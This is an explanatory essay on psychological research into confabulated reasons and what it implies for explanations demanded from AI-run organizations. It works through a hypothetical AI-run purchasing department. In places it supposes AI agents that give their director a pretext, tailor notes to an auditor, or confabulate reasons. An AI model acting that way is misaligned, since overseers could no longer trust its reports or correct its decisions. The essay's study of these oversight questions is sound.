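# How well people can explain their own choices, and what that implies for the reasons demanded of AI-run organizations

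## What a demand for true reasons asks of an organization

A stated reason is the reason a person or organization gives when asked to explain a decision. Since the 1970s, psychologists have reported experiments in which people confidently and sincerely give reasons that had no part in their choices. People also write the reasons that courts, agencies and firms give for much of what they do, so these experiments have become part of a newer debate about how well AI systems should have to explain the decisions they make for an organization. Some philosophers think that demanding true reasons from machines holds them to a higher standard than people have ever met, while others think there are good grounds for a higher standard.

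Suppose a manufacturing firm has a team of AI agents run its purchasing department. AI agents are AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools. These agents compare quotes, place orders and end contracts, while a human director outside the department sets the budget and reviews the larger decisions. The department is therefore a small AI-run organization. The agents drop a supplier of steel brackets that the firm has used for years. When the director asks why, they say they dropped the supplier because its deliveries were late.

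The director can check the delivery log and confirm that the brackets arrived late, but the log doesn't show whether the lateness affected the decision. The agents may have dropped the supplier because a rival quoted a lower price, or because they tended to cut whichever supplier was last on their list.

Early versions of AI-run organizations already exist. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which a lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, with no researcher steering them. AI agents have had less success running businesses. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a network of agents that runs three small digital companies while a human owner approves the most important decisions. One company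 has more than doubled its monthly revenue, another earns slightly less than when Skyfall bought it, and the third is too new to judge. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models started fifteen real businesses, and all of them lost money.

### Four things an overseer may want

The director's "why?" is ambiguous. One thing it can ask for is the actual cause: a factor that made a difference to the decision, so that changing it would have changed the decision or its probability. Take the file that the agents had in front of them, replace the late deliveries with punctual ones, and leave everything else alone. Lateness was an actual cause if

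P(drop the supplier, given late deliveries) ≠ P(drop the supplier, given punctual deliveries).

The definition uses probability because an AI model can respond differently to the same input on different runs. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) uses a stricter notion, on which a causal reason is one "but for which" the action would not have occurred. Both notions can miss causes when a decision has two sufficient ones. If lateness alone would have led to the supplier's rejection, and the rival's price alone would have done so too, removing either one changes nothing. An overseer has to vary the two together to see that they mattered.

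The actual cause of a decision can also be a mistake. Suppose the brackets came on time but a faulty scanner logged them as late. The log entry, not any lateness, then caused the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* makes the same distinction with Othello, whose false belief that Desdemona has been unfaithful explains why he kills her. A director who wants the actual cause needs to hear about the log entry.

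Alternatively, the director may want a justifying reason, a consideration that would make the decision good or permissible whether or not it caused the decision. The encyclopedia's example is a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but the government may have acted because a few ministers had invested in a maker of low-sugar drinks and stood to profit. Likewise, chronic lateness is a good reason to drop a supplier, however the agents reached the decision, and the director can confirm the lateness from the contract and the log alone.

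Babic and colleagues think people subject to automated decisions are owed a justifying reason. They imagine a patient, Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. On their view, a good answer to Tom appeals to things such as how badly he needs the organ and how likely the transplant is to succeed. It also respects limits, such as giving no weight to his race. It need not reconstruct what happened inside the algorithm.

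Sincerity is a separate question because it depends on what the speaker believes. A pretext is a reason the speaker gives while knowing that it was not the actual cause. Overseers have a practical reason to distinguish pretexts from honest errors, since an honest error calls for better ways of finding out the cause, while a pretext casts doubt on everything else the same source has said. People disagree about whether language models believe anything, so judging the sincerity of AI agents requires a substitute for belief. One workable test is whether the agents' own notes and messages contradict the answer they gave. If one agent had written to another that price decided the matter but the director should be told it was deliveries, the firm would be right to treat the answer as a pretext.

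Finally, the director may want a contemporaneous record, meaning reasons written down before or at the moment of decision. The agents in Martin's account used a shared database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. Such entries are written before anyone asks a question, so nobody can have tailored them to the questioner afterwards. But they do not always include reasons. For example, an entry that a contract ended at 10:32 records when it ended but not why. A note that does give reasons can still be wrong when it is written, and agents that expect an auditor to read their notes may write them to satisfy the auditor.

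How much the date of a record matters depends on whether the director wants a justification or an account of the actual cause. Babic and colleagues point out that a justification given after the decision can be just as good. If lateness is a good reason to drop a supplier, it is still a good reason when somebody notices it a month after the decision. Delay is more likely to weaken an account of the actual cause, because the agents may no longer have the information they acted on.

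### Confabulation and its neighbours

People confabulate when they sincerely give a reason that did not actually cause their choice. In *Stranger than Fiction*, the philosopher Bortolotti (2017) uses three imagined shoppers to distinguish confabulation from similar behavior. Each takes the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and explains that it was the brightest.

Sylvia chose the pair of stockings because she thought it was the brightest. She reports her reason correctly, though she is wrong about the brightness. Roberto chose the pair because of its position but doesn't know this, so he confabulates when he says he chose it for its brightness. Position influenced Swati too, but she hears "why?" as a request to defend her choice, not to report its cause, and brightness is the defence that comes to mind.

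All three cases can occur in the purchasing department. The faulty scanner puts the agents in Sylvia's position. If the agents dropped a supplier because it was at the bottom of the list, but answer "late deliveries" because that is the usual reason for dropping one, they are in Roberto's position. Swati's case shows why the wording of the question matters, since a director who wants to know how a decision was made may get a defence of it instead.

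Bortolotti's own definition is wider than the one above, because it includes any sincere explanation that lacks proper grounds, even one that happens to be right. A lucky guess about the brackets would be confabulation under her definition but not under the narrower one. The narrower definition is easier to test, because the tester only has to check whether the stated reason matches the cause. But a lucky guess should not reassure an overseer much, since the next guess may be wrong. AI developers also use the word, often for any fluent falsehood. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists confabulation among the weaknesses of AI agents, and the term there might cover more than false reasons for decisions.

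Bortolotti writes that someone who gives a reason they know is untrue or ungrounded is deceiving, not confabulating. The words can be identical in both cases, so the director cannot tell from a transcript of the department's answer which one occurred.

Confabulation fills the gap that forgetting leaves. Bortolotti describes Henry, a man with brain damage who has been married for thirty years and has four children. He says he has been married for four months. When asked how he can then have four children, he replies that they are adopted. Memory loss explains why he lacks the right answer, but he added the adoption himself, sincerely, to make his story consistent.

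*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes Mona, an AI agent that managed a café in Stockholm and ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. A member of the team behind the experiment suspected that earlier orders had dropped out of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. If so, forgetting alone could explain the bad decision, without any false account of it. If someone had then asked Mona about an order no longer in its context window, "I have no record of that" would have been a correct answer, while inventing a glove shortage would have been confabulation.

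A true but incomplete answer names an actual cause and leaves out others. Suppose the bracket supplier lost the contract both because it delivered late and because a rival charged less. Citing only the late deliveries would not be confabulation, but it can still mislead, because the supplier might hire more drivers and then lose the next contract on price. Every explanation omits something, so a usable standard has to specify which omissions matter. One reasonable standard is that an omission matters if the omitted factor would have kept the outcome the same even after the stated problem was fixed.

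Confabulated reasons do harm partly because they are plausible. *Confabulation*, an essay on the Brains philosophy blog, describes an imaginary member of a hiring panel who recommends Tim over Arya because Tim is more confident and has more relevant experience. The two candidates are in fact equal on both counts, and the panel member prefers Tim because of an unnoticed reaction to Arya's ethnicity and appearance. Confidence and experience are normally good reasons to hire someone, so the explanation makes the bias harder to detect. Similarly, the director who hears "late deliveries" will check the delivery log, because nothing in the answer suggests checking the order of the list.

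### The argument for asking less

Someone might argue that if people confabulate the reasons for their own choices, nobody should expect true reasons from machines either, including those that run organizations.

1. People's stated reasons are often not the actual causes of their decisions.
2. Human institutions therefore cannot reliably give true reasons either.
3. Nobody should impose on AI-run organizations a standard that no human institution meets.
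4. So some weaker standard is the right one.

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019) make a related argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because the critics overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Their position is close to a parity standard, under which AI systems should explain themselves as well as human decision-makers do but need not do better.

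In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones. The second is that, if so, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill disputes only the second premise. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the first, denying that human and AI decisions are equally opaque.

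Each line of the longer argument needs its own kind of evidence. The claim that people are often wrong about their reasons needs evidence from experimental psychology. To identify a false reason, an experimenter must know the actual cause without relying on the participant's word. The usual method, which Nisbett and Wilson used in a well-known 1977 study, is to vary one factor, see whether choices shift with it, and then see whether anyone mentions it. Such an experiment can establish that people are sometimes wrong about their reasons but provide little evidence of how often they are wrong when they choose a supplier or a medical treatment. It also matters whether the participants were reporting a cause, like Roberto, or defending a choice, like Swati.

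None of this evidence tests institutions, so the "therefore" in the second premise is an assumption. Institutions may explain their decisions better than their members explain their own, because they keep minutes and drafts, and colleagues can contradict one another. Some of their decisions also follow a rule that anyone can check. When a contract goes to the lowest bidder, for example, the bids show why that bidder won, whatever the clerk says about it. But institutions may also do worse. Committee members can vote the same way for different reasons, which leaves the committee without a single reason to report, and whoever drafts the explanation may not have taken part in the vote. To test this, researchers could compare the reasons institutions give, often under a legal duty, with their internal documents and the pattern of their decisions. Even if the reasons often turned out to be false,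 that would show only that institutions do not reliably give true reasons, not that they cannot.

Teams of AI agents may have the same trouble saying whose reason counts. Stanciuc reports that at one of the Skyfall businesses, a growth agent and an engineering agent kept passing a website update back and forth because neither took responsibility for it. The network eventually changed its own rules and added a coordinating agent to settle such disputes. An overseer who asked why the update was late could have got a different answer from each agent.

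Whether it is wrong to ask more of AI-run organizations than of human ones is partly a question of fairness, so no experiment can settle it, but facts are still relevant. One possible objection is that nobody could meet the standard, which depends on what AI systems can do. Their operators can sometimes run a counterfactual test, repeating a decision with one factor changed to see whether the outcome changes, which is impossible with a human manager. Another possible objection is that like cases deserve like treatment, which applies only if the cases are alike. Hill thinks the hidden processes behind human decisions are more stable, uniform and safe than those behind AI decisions, and therefore that the cases are not alike.

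The conclusion leaves open which weaker standard to adopt, and the four things the director might want cannot be ranked from strict to lenient. Babic and colleagues would accept justifying reasons, provided the system is also reliable. Someone else might insist on sincerity, or on a contemporaneous record. Choosing a standard requires evidence about what the director, the dropped supplier or an auditor would do with the answer, and what goes wrong if it is false. A rule could require the agents to write down their grounds before ending any contract, with no check on whether those grounds were the actual causes. That would be weaker than a demand for true reasons, but it might still require more than many human purchasing departments now write down.

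## Testing a stated reason by varying its supposed cause

The argument for asking less of AI-run organizations starts from the premise that the reasons people give for their decisions are often not what caused them. Much of the evidence for this premise comes from experiments that vary one possible cause and then ask people what influenced them.

Suppose researchers want to know whether the order of a list affects human purchasing managers. They show 200 managers the same five suppliers and ask each manager which one to drop. The bracket supplier is at the top of the list for a randomly chosen half of the managers and at the bottom for the other half. If 30 of the 100 managers who see it at the top drop it, and 50 of the 100 who see it at the bottom do, the order probably made a difference, because nothing else differed systematically between the groups. The researchers then ask all the managers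 for their reasons. If nearly all of them talk about price and delivery, and deny that the order mattered even when asked directly, some of them are wrong about their own decisions.

The comparison suggests that the order changed only about 20 of the decisions made by the 100 managers who saw the supplier at the bottom. About 30 others would have dropped it wherever it appeared on the list, and they are right to say that the order made no difference. Nobody can tell which managers the order influenced, because each of them saw only one list. Much of the criticism of these experiments concerns using a difference between groups to judge each manager's report about a single decision.

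Researchers can also vary something that turns out to have no effect on people's choices. If people say it influenced them, their explanation is wrong.

### What Nisbett and Wilson found

Nisbett and Wilson, two psychologists at the University of Michigan, made this method famous with *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which reported a series of their own small studies and reviewed many older ones. By May 2006 the paper had 2,633 citations, according to *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006).

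In one of the studies, 81 male psychology students memorized a list of word pairs and then did a word-association task. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs to bring a particular answer to mind. For example, students who had memorized "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight such pairs doubled the share of intended answers, from 10% to 20%. Right after the task, the researchers asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all of the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

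When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said that the words had probably had an effect. To see whether such answers followed the real influence, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an awareness ratio for each target word:

awareness ratio = (students who reported an influence) ÷ (students whom the pair influenced)

Nobody can directly observe how many students the word pair influenced, which is the bottom number in the awareness ratio. The researchers estimated it by subtracting the number of students who gave the target word without having seen the pair from the number who gave it after memorizing the pair. Suppose 8 of 40 students who memorized "ocean-moon" say "Tide," and 4 of 40 who never saw the pair also say it. The pair then influenced about 8 − 4 = 4 students. If one student reports an influence, the awareness ratio is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. If six do,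 it is 150%, and at least two of them are probably mistaken.

The real ratios ran from 0 to 244%. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others many more students reported one than the pair had probably affected. Even a ratio of 100% would not have shown that the students knew what had influenced them, since the four who reported an influence could have been the four who would have said "Tide" anyway. The ratio is also unstable when the counts are small. If two more students in the second group had happened to say "Tide," the estimate of influenced students would have fallen from four to two, and every ratio would have doubled. So one would expect some of the wide range just from dividing by small, uncertain numbers.

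The best-known of the studies came about by accident. The researchers had set up tables in shops to test whether the smell of clothes affected people's opinion of them. It did not, but the position of the clothes did. They asked 378 passersby to judge four different nightgowns, and 52 to judge four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. In both cases people chose the rightmost item far more often than chance. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

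A later paper by the same two researchers gave the split for the stockings as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% from left to right, which works out at 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. An even split would have been 13 each. If the imbalance was not luck, position must have moved at least 11 people to the right-hand half of the table (3 to the third pair and 8 to the fourth). It may have moved many more, but it need not have moved all 52, so some of the people who denied its influence may have been correct.

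In another study, people got the direction of cause and effect wrong. Students watched a filmed interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half of them saw him answer questions warmly, and half saw him act like a rigid, distrustful autocrat. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both films, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Both groups denied that their liking for the teacher had affected those ratings. Those who saw the cold version said instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

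### Naming causes that had no effect

These studies mainly found that people leave out a real cause, so none of them shows very clearly that people name false ones. The evidence for that is more direct where researchers varied something that turned out to have no effect.

In one such study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read the whole scene. Others read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib, without a passage describing the baby, or without either. All rated its emotional impact on a seven-point scale, and the average ratings with and without each passage differed by less than a tenth of a point. Yet 86% of those who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact.

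In a similar study, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on how they rated the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Another group watched the film out of focus, which had no detectable effect either, and only 27% of them claimed an effect. Nisbett and Wilson describe this group's reports as the only reasonably accurate set they found.

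They also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and people had to tie them together. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked across the room and casually set a cord in motion. They then typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they had solved it, they said things like "It just dawned on me," and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint.

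Even that third may have been guessing. Before giving the real hint, Maier had shown some people a decoy by twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found to be no help. Everyone who saw the decoy credited it with the solution and denied that the real hint had played any part. A weight on a cord resembles the solution more closely than a moving cord does, so it is a more plausible explanation.

Nisbett and Wilson explain all of their results in roughly this way. They argue that people asked why they did something consider what would usually cause a person to do it and give the most plausible answer, rather than looking back at the process. For example, someone asked why they enjoyed a party says that they liked the people there. According to Nisbett and Wilson, this person has consulted a general idea of why anyone enjoys parties, and has at most quickly checked that their worst enemies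 were absent.

Under this theory, stated reasons can still be true, because shared ideas about causes are often right. People will give the right reason whenever the real influence is easy to notice, plausible, and free of plausible rivals. They should do worst with influences that seem too trivial to matter, such as the order in which they saw things, and with events that did not happen. For example, a purchasing manager might come to dislike a supplier partly because its representative never called, but is unlikely to think of the missing call as a reason.

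### Comparing people with outsiders

If people explain themselves by applying shared theories, outsiders who hold the same theories should explain them equally well. The observer comparison tests this prediction. Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, ran the version most important to the 1977 paper's argument.

Female participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counselor at a crisis center. The researchers varied five facts independently: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her excellent grades, whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. The participants rated how likable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how much each fact had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions,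 such as how much they would like someone if they knew the person was physically attractive.

The researchers compared the averages using correlations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 means they have no such relation, and a negative number means one tends to fall as the other rises.

| Rating | Participants' reports compared with observers' | Participants' reports compared with the real effects |
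|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |

The participants accurately reported what influenced their ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows that good grades are supposed to count, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). On the other three ratings, the participants' reports were almost unrelated to what had actually influenced them, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report does not show self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than one an outsider could give from a general description of the situation.

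This criterion is useful for judging explanations from both people and machines. If the purchasing director could have guessed "late deliveries" without asking, hearing it from the agents adds little evidence about how they decided.

### The objections

Nisbett and Wilson raised several of the objections themselves. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the results cannot show how often people are wrong in general. They add that they were bad at picking them, since most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect and many they expected not to matter did. They accept that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that others may have said a passage or a noise influenced them because they thought the experimenter wanted them to.

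They also concede that the influences they planted may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response. A student who explained his answer of "Tide" by saying that his mother used it may therefore have given a true but incomplete reason. If the word pair worked only on people who already knew the brand well, both the pair and his mother were causes. The decoy in Maier's experiment and the crib passage in Updike's scene are better evidence of confabulation, because people cited influences that had no effect that the researchers could measure.

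Adair and Spinner (1981) argue in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* that the 1977 evidence does not hold up once one allows for people responding to what experimenters seem to want, and that the review of earlier research was selective. In the film study, for example, the experimenter apologized for the poor viewing conditions and then asked students to mark which ratings the noise had affected, so a cooperative student might well have marked some to oblige. The stockings result is harder to explain this way, because the interviewers suggested the true answer and people rejected it.

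In 1978, Smith and Miller objected that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests, and that a reanalysis of Nisbett and Bellows's data gave clear evidence that participants did have access to their own mental processes. The correlations in the table are less reliable than they look, because each compares just five pairs of averages, one for each fact in the file. Averaging also hides individual differences. If one participant liked the applicant less for spilling coffee, another liked her more for it, and both said so, their accurate reports would cancel out.

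Smith and Miller also complained, more basically, that nobody could prove the theory wrong. If people get their reasons wrong, this counts as evidence that they lack access to the process, but if they get them right, Nisbett and Wilson can reply that they applied a shared theory that happened to be correct. The observer comparison was supposed to show which explanation was right, but it did not settle the question for long. Johansson and colleagues describe how research on it stalled in the 1980s, and quote the psychologist Peter White, who judged the original proposal "at present untestable." White argued that nobody could say how much introspection, the observation of one's own mind, contributes to a report, and that nobody had clearly distinguished a mental process from its products. Johansson and colleagues used a different method, choice blindness, in which the experimenter secretly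 swaps the option a person chose.

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) tries to say when people's reports can be trusted. On its model, people can accurately report what they were paying attention to if they do so during the task or very soon afterwards. They have to infer the answers to other questions. Ericsson and Simon think that most of the questions in the 1977 review were of this second kind. Some were asked too late, and others contained so much background that people could answer without consulting their memory. Many, in effect, asked people to compare themselves with a group they had never been in. A student can remember thinking about his mother's laundry, but he can't remember what he would have said without the word pair, because that never happened.

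The complaint about delay is weaker against the word-pair study, where the questions came immediately and the students still remembered the pairs. The point about comparisons is stronger, and it explains why such errors are so easy to produce. But the errors still matter, because anyone who asks what actually caused a decision is asking how it would have gone under different conditions, and memory of a single decision may not contain that comparison.

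Ericsson and Simon's remedy, having people think aloud as they work, can change how well they do the work. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, had 24 students do four kinds of task, sometimes silently and sometimes thinking aloud. Thinking aloud raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points in choosing between two gambles, a task that Ericsson and Simon's theory had predicted it would not affect. It lowered their accuracy by 14 points in adding three-digit numbers, and did not significantly change it in the other two tasks, anagrams and visual puzzles. When the students worked silently and reported their thoughts immediately afterwards, they forgot or invented a substantial amount in all four tasks. A record made during a decision may thus be more accurate than one made later, but making it can change the decision.

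*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, returns to the stockings to defend introspection. It argues that skeptics confuse the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process, and that introspection can reveal only the process. It also argues that they confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. On this view, a shopper could know that she was comparing how sheer the stockings were without knowing that their position was affecting how sheer they looked.

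This defense of introspection may succeed, but it doesn't help an overseer much. A director who asks why the firm lost a supplier wants to know what made the difference, including anything outside the comparison that affected it. If introspection never reveals such causes, the director needs another way to find them.

### Does position really matter?

The stocking study is evidence of a false or missing reason only if position affected the choices, and later studies disagree about when it does. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, reviews the results. One team found the rightward bias with athletic socks, but only when passersby were in a hurry. A researcher found that shoppers in Californian supermarkets preferred the middle, taking 52% of their items from the center row when identical products stood in three rows. Two studies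 of shelf displays found no effect of horizontal position.

Nakajima and colleagues did find a rightward bias in Japan. Diners at a campus cafeteria took about 129 pairs of chopsticks from the right-hand bin for every 66 from the left. The effect was much smaller in supermarkets, where shoppers choosing from four rows of identical products took 29% from the rightmost row and 21% from the leftmost.

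An earlier experiment by Nakajima and two other colleagues suggests one reason for the disagreement. To get people to pick goods off the shelves with a particular hand, they put a blood-pressure cuff on the other arm, on a pretext. People using their right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and those using their left hand took 63% from the leftmost. Position can evidently have a large effect, but its direction depends on details such as which hand is free.

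Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, also found that the rightward bias appears only in a specific spatial arrangement. They found that people can predict the bias correctly with enough help imagining the situation, which counts against the idea that position is too strange a cause for anyone to think of. This also suggests that having people picture a choice in detail before they explain it could produce better explanations.

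The mixed results make the stockings study weak evidence for any general claim about human self-knowledge. They do less to weaken the wider finding that people leave out influences of this type, because the word-pair study, the halo study and Maier's cord experiment also support it.

### A hundred choices each

In 2025 the psychologists Morris, Carlson and colleagues published a much larger test, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Its results were far more favorable to people's explanations of their own choices. It used data from 1,144 Americans in five studies. In three of the studies, 723 people made choices and then explained them. In the other two, 421 observers tried to explain someone else's choices.

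Each person choosing saw 100 pairs of options. In two studies the options were homes to rent, and in the third they were films, with the participant having to watch the trailer for one of them. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them they would have to report it. Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said which of several shortcuts they had used.

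With 100 choices from one person, the researchers could estimate what had driven that person's decisions, which nobody can do with one choice each from two groups. They began from a standard model, in which a person gives every attribute a weight and adds up the results:

value of an option = (weight 1 × attribute 1) + (weight 2 × attribute 2) + … + (weight 9 × attribute 9)

The person then tends to choose the option with the higher value, and does so more reliably the larger the gap. In the usual form of the model,

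P(choose A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (value of A − value of B))),

where b measures how consistently the person follows the values. A computer searches for the weights that best fit the 100 choices. Because the attributes changed from one pair to the next, a fitted weight is close to a measure of actual cause: it estimates how far the person's probability of choosing a home would shift if, say, its size were different.

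People often simplify, so the researchers allowed for three shortcuts. A person may consider only one attribute, weigh several attributes equally, or note which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. These shortcuts, their combinations, and the full calculation make six possible methods.

How a person combines attributes can change which option they choose. For example, someone might give size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.5 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen. The full calculation multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, which gives A 0.715 and B 0.575, so the person chooses A. If the same person weighs the two attributes equally, A scores 1.1 and B scores 1.5, so they choose B. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that everyone used the full calculation. Morris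 and colleagues found that only 40% did, so some of the earlier work probably marked accurate reports as wrong.

For each person, the researchers then calculated the correlation between the nine weights the person reported and the nine the computer had fitted.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
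| Leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Counting only each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they could score a perfect correlation just by naming it. Others might have scored well merely by knowing which attributes they had ignored. The third and fourth rows of the table show that the correlations fall when the researchers set these easy cases aside, but stay well above zero.

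People were less accurate about their method. Between 35 and 47% identified all their shortcuts correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Some of the apparent errors may come from the fitting procedure, which identified the right shortcuts for somewhat over 80 to 90% of simulated choosers whose methods the researchers knew. Morris and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower bound on what people know.

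The observers had a better chance of explaining the choices accurately than those in Nisbett and Bellows's study, who had worked from a bare description. Each watched all 100 choices made by one of the original participants and earned a bonus for explaining them accurately. The participants got no such bonus but still explained their own choices better. Their average correlation was higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. The participants were also more likely to name the right method, although the evidence for this is weaker.

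So people's reports passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. People could not have been relying only on widely shared theories and what they could infer from watching themselves choose, because the observers had both too. They may still have used some other kind of private knowledge. For example, someone who has always hated small apartments could infer that size must have mattered. Morris and colleagues don't claim to have ruled this out, but they think it is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, since people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the chooser.

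Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists guessed the average correlation for the studies of homes. Their average guess was 0.44, while the actual figures were 0.80 and 0.86. Only three of the scientists guessed as high as 0.80, and senior faculty were further off than graduate students. Their prediction that 36% of people would correctly name their own method was almost exactly right. If experts underestimate how well people understand their own choices, an argument that excuses AI systems because people also explain their choices poorly may start from too low a baseline.

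### How both can be right

In 2025, Morris and colleagues asked people about attributes they were supposed to weigh, which were listed in a table in front of them. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked about influences that nobody would think of as a reason, such as a memorized word or an item's position on a table. A person can know how much they cared about size and price and still miss an influence they never considered.

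The design of the 2025 studies kept out the second kind of influence. The researchers shuffled the order of the attributes and the sides on which the two options appeared, so that position would not be confused with anything else. They also excluded anyone who picked the same side in more than 80% of the choices. These precautions are sensible in a study of how people weigh attributes, but the exclusion would have removed anyone with a strong bias toward the option on the right, which is the bias the stocking shoppers failed to report.

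Nisbett and Wilson had predicted part of this pattern. They expected accurate reports where the real influences are noticeable and plausible, and they cited research in which stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could say, at least roughly, how they had weighed the evidence. They attributed this to training, which teaches stockbrokers what to look at. They suggested checking whether a broker's account of how a colleague chooses would predict the broker's own choices as well as the broker's self-report did. The observers in 2025 provided a similar check, and their lower scores suggest that shared knowledge is only part of the explanation. All nine attributes were plausible reasons for choosing a home, so participants could not have used a general theory of what people want to work out which ones they had relied on themselves.

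The source of the extra accuracy is still disputed. Nisbett and Wilson always accepted that people have private knowledge of their intentions and of what they were attending to. Someone who decided early on to go by size alone would know it, and Nisbett and Wilson would count this as knowledge of an intention, not of a mental process. An overseer can leave that question open, since a report of an intention is useful as long as the person acted on it.

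These findings suggest that when a human purchasing manager says "I dropped them because of late deliveries", the reason is fairly likely to be true if delivery times were in the file and the manager was comparing suppliers on them. The statement is much weaker evidence that nothing else mattered, because the manager may not know that the supplier's place at the bottom of the list tipped a close decision. The evidence therefore supports some parts of the premise that people's stated reasons are often not the actual causes better than others. There is good evidence that people leave out causes they did not notice, and some evidence that they name plausible causes that had no effect. There is little evidence that people are generally wrong about the considerations they deliberately weighed, and no study described here gives an error rate for everyday decisions.

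The 2025 result may not hold for decisions unlike those in the experiment. Real choices seldom come as a table with nine labeled rows, and when nobody has listed the attributes, people may be less aware of which ones they are using. The participants knew from the start that they should watch how they chose, and they made the same kind of low-stakes choice a hundred times, which may have encouraged simple strategies that are easy to report. They also had little motive to hide anything. Morris and colleagues note that in choices about other people, someone may prefer not to know about their bias, or may know and not want to admit it. Managers choosing between job applicants are in that position much more often than people choosing a film.

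Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. Nothing the researchers measured about people reliably predicted it, including questionnaires on how much insight people thought they had into themselves. A director deciding whose explanation to believe would therefore get little help from asking people how well they know their own minds.

Morris and colleagues propose an experiment that would directly connect the two bodies of work. They would add to their task the kind of subtle visual cues that other researchers have found can change how people weigh attributes, then ask people how their choices changed. If people could report the change, their accuracy would be hard to explain without introspection. If they could not, a single experiment would show both that people know what they weighed and that they do not know what altered the weights.

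## Testing a stated reason by switching the choice

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from groups, so they could rarely say that any one person's reason was false. The choice blindness procedure avoids this problem. An experimenter asks someone to choose between two options, secretly swaps them, and asks why the person chose the one now in front of them. If the person accepts this option as their choice and praises a feature that only it has, the experimenter knows that the feature was not the reason for the original choice.

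Suppose a purchasing manager picks supplier A over supplier B, and a clerk hands back B's file by mistake. When the director asks why, the manager says, "I wanted someone local." If only B is local, we can tell that the stated reason is false without comparing groups of managers. An answer like "they seemed reliable" would be harder to judge, because it could fit either supplier.

### Swapping faces

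In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. After the person pointed, the experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the card hidden behind the chosen one across the table, covering the original with his sleeve. The person picked up the card, which showed the face they had not chosen, and explained the choice.

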